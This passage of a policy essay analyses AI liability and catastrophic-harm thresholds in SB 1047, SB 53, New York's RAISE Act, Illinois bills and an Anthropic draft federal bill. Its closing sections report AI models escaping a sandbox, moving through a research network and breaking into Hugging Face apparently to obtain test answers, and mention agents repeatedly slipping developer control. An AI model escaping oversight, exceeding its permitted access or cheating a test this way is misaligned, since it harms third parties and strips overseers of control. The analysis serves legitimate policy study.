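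Weil acknowledges that existing law is also a poor fit. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and no precedent bases them on a disaster that did not happen. There is also a constitutional limit. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be acceptable. If the smaller incident did $300 million of damage, a $9 billion punitive award would be 30 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the changes he wants, but a statute would not remove the constitutional problem.

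The scheme also depends on smaller incidents happening first. In an essay for Noema, Weil describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it gets a chance to escape human control. Such a system might give no warning, leaving no earlier case in which to award the damages. He concedes that his approach works badly if developers expect few near misses. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small incidents without making a catastrophe less likely. To avoid this, he would allow the extra damages only to the extent that precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one, which is another hard question for the jury.

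Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities. This would make more money available to pay a judgment, and a developer would have to convince a cautious insurer before releasing a model. But no insurer can cover a trillion-dollar loss. Nuclear power has the same problem. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as Kierans and colleagues describe it, caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get. Victims can collect quickly up to the cap, but the cap doesn't reduce the damage an accident could do. An AI catastrophe might also cross borders, and Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the law on compensation for cross-border harm is especially undeveloped.

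Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles insolvency better than strict liability because a bankrupt company loses everything under strict liability whatever precautions it took, while good precautions might save it under negligence. In his example, a company worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns follow from his figures.

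| Safety program | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe | Expected loss to society | Company's expected payment if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the company chooses the basic program because it costs $60 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced one. Under negligence, the company chooses the advanced program if a court would accept it as reasonable care, because it then pays $50 million for the program and owes no damages.

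Ramakrishnan believes that negligence also gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program, which is clearly the best for society. On these figures, that incentive is too weak. Even if the court required the comprehensive program, a company that cared only about money would run the basic one and risk bankruptcy, since $60 million is much less than $200 million. Negligence works better than strict liability here only when the court requires less than it should.

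Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making officers and directors personally liable for certain catastrophic harms if the company had not hired independent experts to investigate the risk. He doubts that any such reform would be enough. A company facing lawsuits has reason not to look for dangers, because its own test results can become evidence against it. If it expects a ruinous judgment, it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks in advance, and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

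That is close to the reverse of Anthropic's position in July 2024. Weil still puts liability first. In 2024, Ramakrishnan and two co-authors called tort law a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replied that only liability deals directly with the central problem that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) then answered Kevin Frazier's argument that norms for AI were still too young for tort law to rely on. Anthropic had used much the same immaturity as a reason to prefer liability to rules.

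### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, without settling these disputes. In his message to the Senate, Newsom (2024) objected to the test for covered models. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He did not mention the $500 million figure, the definition of critical harm or the standard of care.

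The point about smaller models is reasonable, but it supports covering more developers, which most of the bill's opponents did not want. The point about basic functions is weaker, because the duties concerned critical harm and a model's ability to summarize emails would hardly have mattered. Zvi Mowshowitz responded that the required safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it.

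Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state should act before a catastrophe, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe." He wanted safety protocols as well as severe consequences for bad actors. Calvin, quoted in a California State Senate press release, called the veto a dangerous gamble because catastrophic threats might develop quickly. The legislature could have met the objections in Newsom's message by changing only which models the definition of critical harm applied to, without changing its wording.

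## How similar thresholds came to trigger disclosure, immunity and blocking powers, 2025 to 2026

After the veto, lawmakers in other states and in Washington kept a threshold for very large harms, but raised the dollar figure to $1 billion and replaced the undefined "mass casualties" with a specific number of casualties. They differed on what should happen when a harm, or the risk of one, reached that threshold.

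| Measure | Size of harm | Listed causes | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; criminal conduct by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Published safety protocol, incident reports, and a ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk |
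| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | Expert-level help with such a weapon; a cyberattack or certain crimes by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | Published safety framework and incident reports |
| RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Disclosure and incident reports, with no ban |
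| Illinois SB 3444, 2026 (not enacted) | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage | Includes the same four kinds of weapon | Immunity, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, October 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion | A bioweapon; a model escaping its developer's control; a cyberattack | A federal court may block the model if the risk is foreseeable and imminent |

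### The RAISE Act as New York first passed it

The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), describes the RAISE Act as inspired by SB 1047. Like SB 1047, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed in June, uses the term "critical harm" and requires that a developer's model have "caused or materially enabled" it.

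The New York definition covers only two kinds of cause and has no comparable-severity clause, so Quintin Pope's worry about a catch-all does not apply to it. It also has no separate clause on cyberattacks. The attack on the hospital network would therefore not qualify, both because $600 million in damage is too little and because a human gang ran the attack. Even $2 billion in damage would qualify only if the model had acted with no meaningful human intervention. The definition is wider than SB 1047's in one respect, because financial loss counts for weapons too, so a radiological device that only closed a port could qualify.

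The Act says more than SB 1047 did about harm that someone else inflicts with a model's help. Such harm counts only if three things are true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing it about.
- The other person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

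If a court read the definition literally, the word "probable" would exclude most weapons cases, which the definition was mainly written to cover. Any developer can foresee that someone might try to make a nerve agent with its model, but few could call that the probable result of a release. A court might instead require only that the general kind of misuse be foreseeable, as judges often do in negligence cases.

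New York's bill required a large developer, before deploying a model, to write and publish a safety protocol, keep records of its tests, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. The developer could not deploy the model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it had 72 hours to report a safety incident. The Attorney General could seek an injunction or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 1047's maximum penalties rose with the cost of training. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the maximum for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047 and $10 million under New York's bill.

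Supporters saw the bill as a necessary guardrail, while critics feared that it would slow innovation and split national policy, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that it was "centrally a transparency bill". He rejected the claim that legislators had rushed it, and he was scathing about opponents who invoked New York's 9,000 startups. None of those startups would have had to do anything, because the Act covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. But his description leaves out the Act's ban on releasing certain models, which a developer could have violated even if it had published a flawless protocol and reported every incident on time.

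Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the RAISE Act was too broad and that minor, technical violations could bring fines of millions of dollars. The text partly supports him. Unlike SB 1047, the Act did not make penalties depend on actual harm or an imminent risk, so a report filed late, on the fourth day, could in principle bring a $10 million fine. But courts had to set the amount by the severity of the violation, which made a ruinous fine for a late report unlikely.

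### Disclosure in California, and then in New York

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Scott Wiener, in September 2025. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to harm of the size in the table. The harm has to come from a single incident, so small losses from separate incidents can't be added together to reach the threshold. A million separate frauds of $1,000 each would total $1 billion but would be hard to describe as one incident. Murder, assault, extortion and theft are the crimes that count when an unsupervised model commits them.

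SB 53 has three exclusions. The first covers information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, a broad term for general-purpose AI. This wording meets the concern that California committee staff raised in 2024 and drops the disputed "ordinary person" test. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

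SB 53 reuses the earlier $500 million harm figure as a revenue threshold. A developer with annual revenue above that amount must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. Breaking these rules, or failing to follow its own framework, carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 contains no general duty of care and no ban on release. It is much like the first half of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal, a safety plan that the company writes for itself, but it omits the second half, which would make the company liable for a poor plan after a catastrophe.

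The exact numbers matter even less for disclosure than they did under SB 1047, because a developer writing its framework has no reason to work out whether an attack would hurt 45 people or 55. The definition directs companies to write about risks such as pandemics and escaped models instead of biased hiring software.

New York then brought its law closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amendments of March 2026 replaced "critical harm" with SB 53's "catastrophic risk," which halved the casualty threshold, but they also removed the ban on deployment, the strongest consequence the threshold had triggered. Comparing only the casualty figures would therefore make the Act look stricter than before. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

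### Immunity in Illinois

Illinois's SB 3444 would instead use the threshold to shield developers from liability. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that, under the bill, a frontier developer would not be liable for harm above the threshold unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, the developer would need a public safety plan, but the bill included no measure to enforce it.

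Suppose a careless developer's model helps someone make a chemical weapon, and the attack seriously injures 99 people. Each of them can sue for negligence. If the attack seriously injures 100 people, none of them can. Property owners would likewise lose their claims once their losses passed $1 billion, so a developer might owe $900 million for a disaster below that threshold but nothing for a larger one.

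OpenAI supported the bill, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Gabriel Weil told Munis that the approach was "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that intent and recklessness are not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, where fault often does not matter. OpenAI later reversed its position, according to press reports.

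A better argument for immunity than the ones OpenAI made is that if a developer could never pay part of the loss, immunity for that part changes little. But that argument supports only a cap at what the company can pay, and the largest AI companies can pay well over $1 billion. The nuclear industry's cap also comes with insurance that pays victims quickly, and a safety plan that nobody can enforce is a poor substitute for that insurance.

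Anthropic backed a rival Illinois bill, SB 3261. Its reporting system covered incidents that risked killing or seriously injuring 50 or more people. The bill also made developers liable if a model caused the death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress of even one child. A state may reasonably want early warning of one sort of danger and compensation for another.

Illinois enacted a different measure, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The report calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

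### A federal power to block a model

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under its central rule, as summarized in Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the threshold. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the numbers mirror California's. California's law uses them to determine what a company must write about, whereas the draft bill would use them to limit when the government may act.

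The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who test the model. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of not suspending the model.

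Commerce would find it harder to prove imminence than to reach the $1 billion threshold. Suppose it learns that a new model can plan and run attacks like the one on the hospital network, and expects the first to cause about $600 million of damage. That estimate alone would not support a case, but a competent lawyer could get past $1 billion by pointing to a second hospital chain. To prove imminence, the department would need to show that the harm was close at hand, perhaps without knowing who the attackers were. Misuse by strangers at some point in the next two years may not count as imminent. The department would face nearly the same problem if the threshold were $100 million.

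Critics therefore focused on the procedure in Anthropic's draft, comparing it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both would require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft set no standards or licensing for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time, but the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards. Hashim did praise the draft's provisions on company security and containment failures, which he thought improved on the FRONTIER Act.

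Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the draft's contents "sensible policies" that the company had advocated since June. After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft put existing proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replied that anyone who circulates a bill is asking for what it contains, even if it falls short of their ideal.

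In a December post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, further conceded that the company should not have presented the document as if it were a complete bill and that its clause overriding state law was too broad. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) published the post in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei wrote that federal rules should mainly set a minimum and that regulation should be able to delay or stop a release that poses major safety risks. That test is looser than the draft's, though "major" would still need a definition.

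Congress has also considered liability without such a threshold. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems and allow a single injured person to sue.

### Working out a threshold from expected harm

All of these thresholds measure how severe an event would be. The laws address how likely it is through words such as "unreasonable", "material" or "imminent". *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses risk thresholds, which combine severity and likelihood, for example by limiting how much a model may raise the probability of a given amount of damage. The paper finds them more principled than capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do, but harder to apply because the probabilities are so uncertain. It recommends that companies use risk thresholds to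 help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

Suppose a regulator will accept an expected loss of $1 million a year from a model. It can then tolerate a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of a $1 billion attack, or a 1-in-100 chance of a $100 million attack. A model with a 1-in-20 annual chance of causing a $100 million attack has an expected loss of $5 million a year, five times the limit. But $100 million is far below every threshold in the table, so a law based only on severity would ignore this model and regulate the one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 billion attack, even though that model's expected loss is lower.

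A floor can still make sense, because other law handles smaller losses reasonably well and a regulator with a small staff has to start somewhere. The figures look like round numbers, but the implied value per casualty is plausible. SB 53 treats 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million each, while the first RAISE Act implied $10 million each. The US Department of Transportation has recently valued a prevented death at around $13 million, although a serious injury would normally be valued at less than a death.

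### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service connecting their isolated environment to the outside, and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the tests.

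In this case, unsupervised models evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, which is the kind of event SB 53 describes. But nobody died, and no one has suggested that the damage came close to $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage, by contrast, easily exceeded SB 1047's damage threshold but was probably not the kind of event that bill covered.

California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. As KQED explains, most of the definition requires an injury or a catastrophe, so the law did not oblige OpenAI to report the break-in. One part requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. One could argue that this exception does not apply because OpenAI designed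 its test to elicit hacking, not deception, but someone would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI rather than only exploiting a flaw in its network.

New York's original text would have handled this better. It required a report within 72 hours when a model autonomously did something other than what a user had asked, or when technical controls failed critically, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. An escape followed by a break-in at another company is strong evidence of that. SB 1047 had a similar rule. Both used the high threshold to define the harm at risk, but required a report even if that harm had not occurred. New York's ban on deployment would not have applied, because the Act did not treat evaluating a model as deploying it.

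American pilots have reported near misses for decades, because near misses far outnumber crashes and often have the same causes. A duty to report only confirmed harm produces its first report after harm has occurred, when there is least left to prevent. It keeps the state from receiving too many reports of trivial incidents, but New York's requirement of demonstrable evidence would have excluded most of those as well.

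California sued OpenAI on November 16 under older, more general laws. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit makes two main claims, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. One is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other is that its dangerous practices are a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. Neither claim requires a minimum amount of damage, and neither Smalley nor Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports an estimate of the loss.

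Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. He also seeks restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each time as one violation, the penalties for 80 would total $200,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court might count violations quite differently, but the order to change practices is probably the more important remedy.

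OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. It points to the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned, and its stronger safeguards. Bonta has yet to prove his allegations, and a court may not accept that testing inside a company is a public nuisance. He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and withheld details of other incidents. A duty to report near misses would have entitled the state to some of those details without a subpoena.

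The suit could proceed because SB 53 had left these other laws in force. Anthropic's October draft might have limited such suits. According to Hashim, it was written to stop state courts, as well as legislatures, from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Bonta could presumably still have pursued OpenAI for deceptive promises about safety, but he would have been much less likely to win an order halting a dangerous model. Commerce could have requested such an order only if it showed an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
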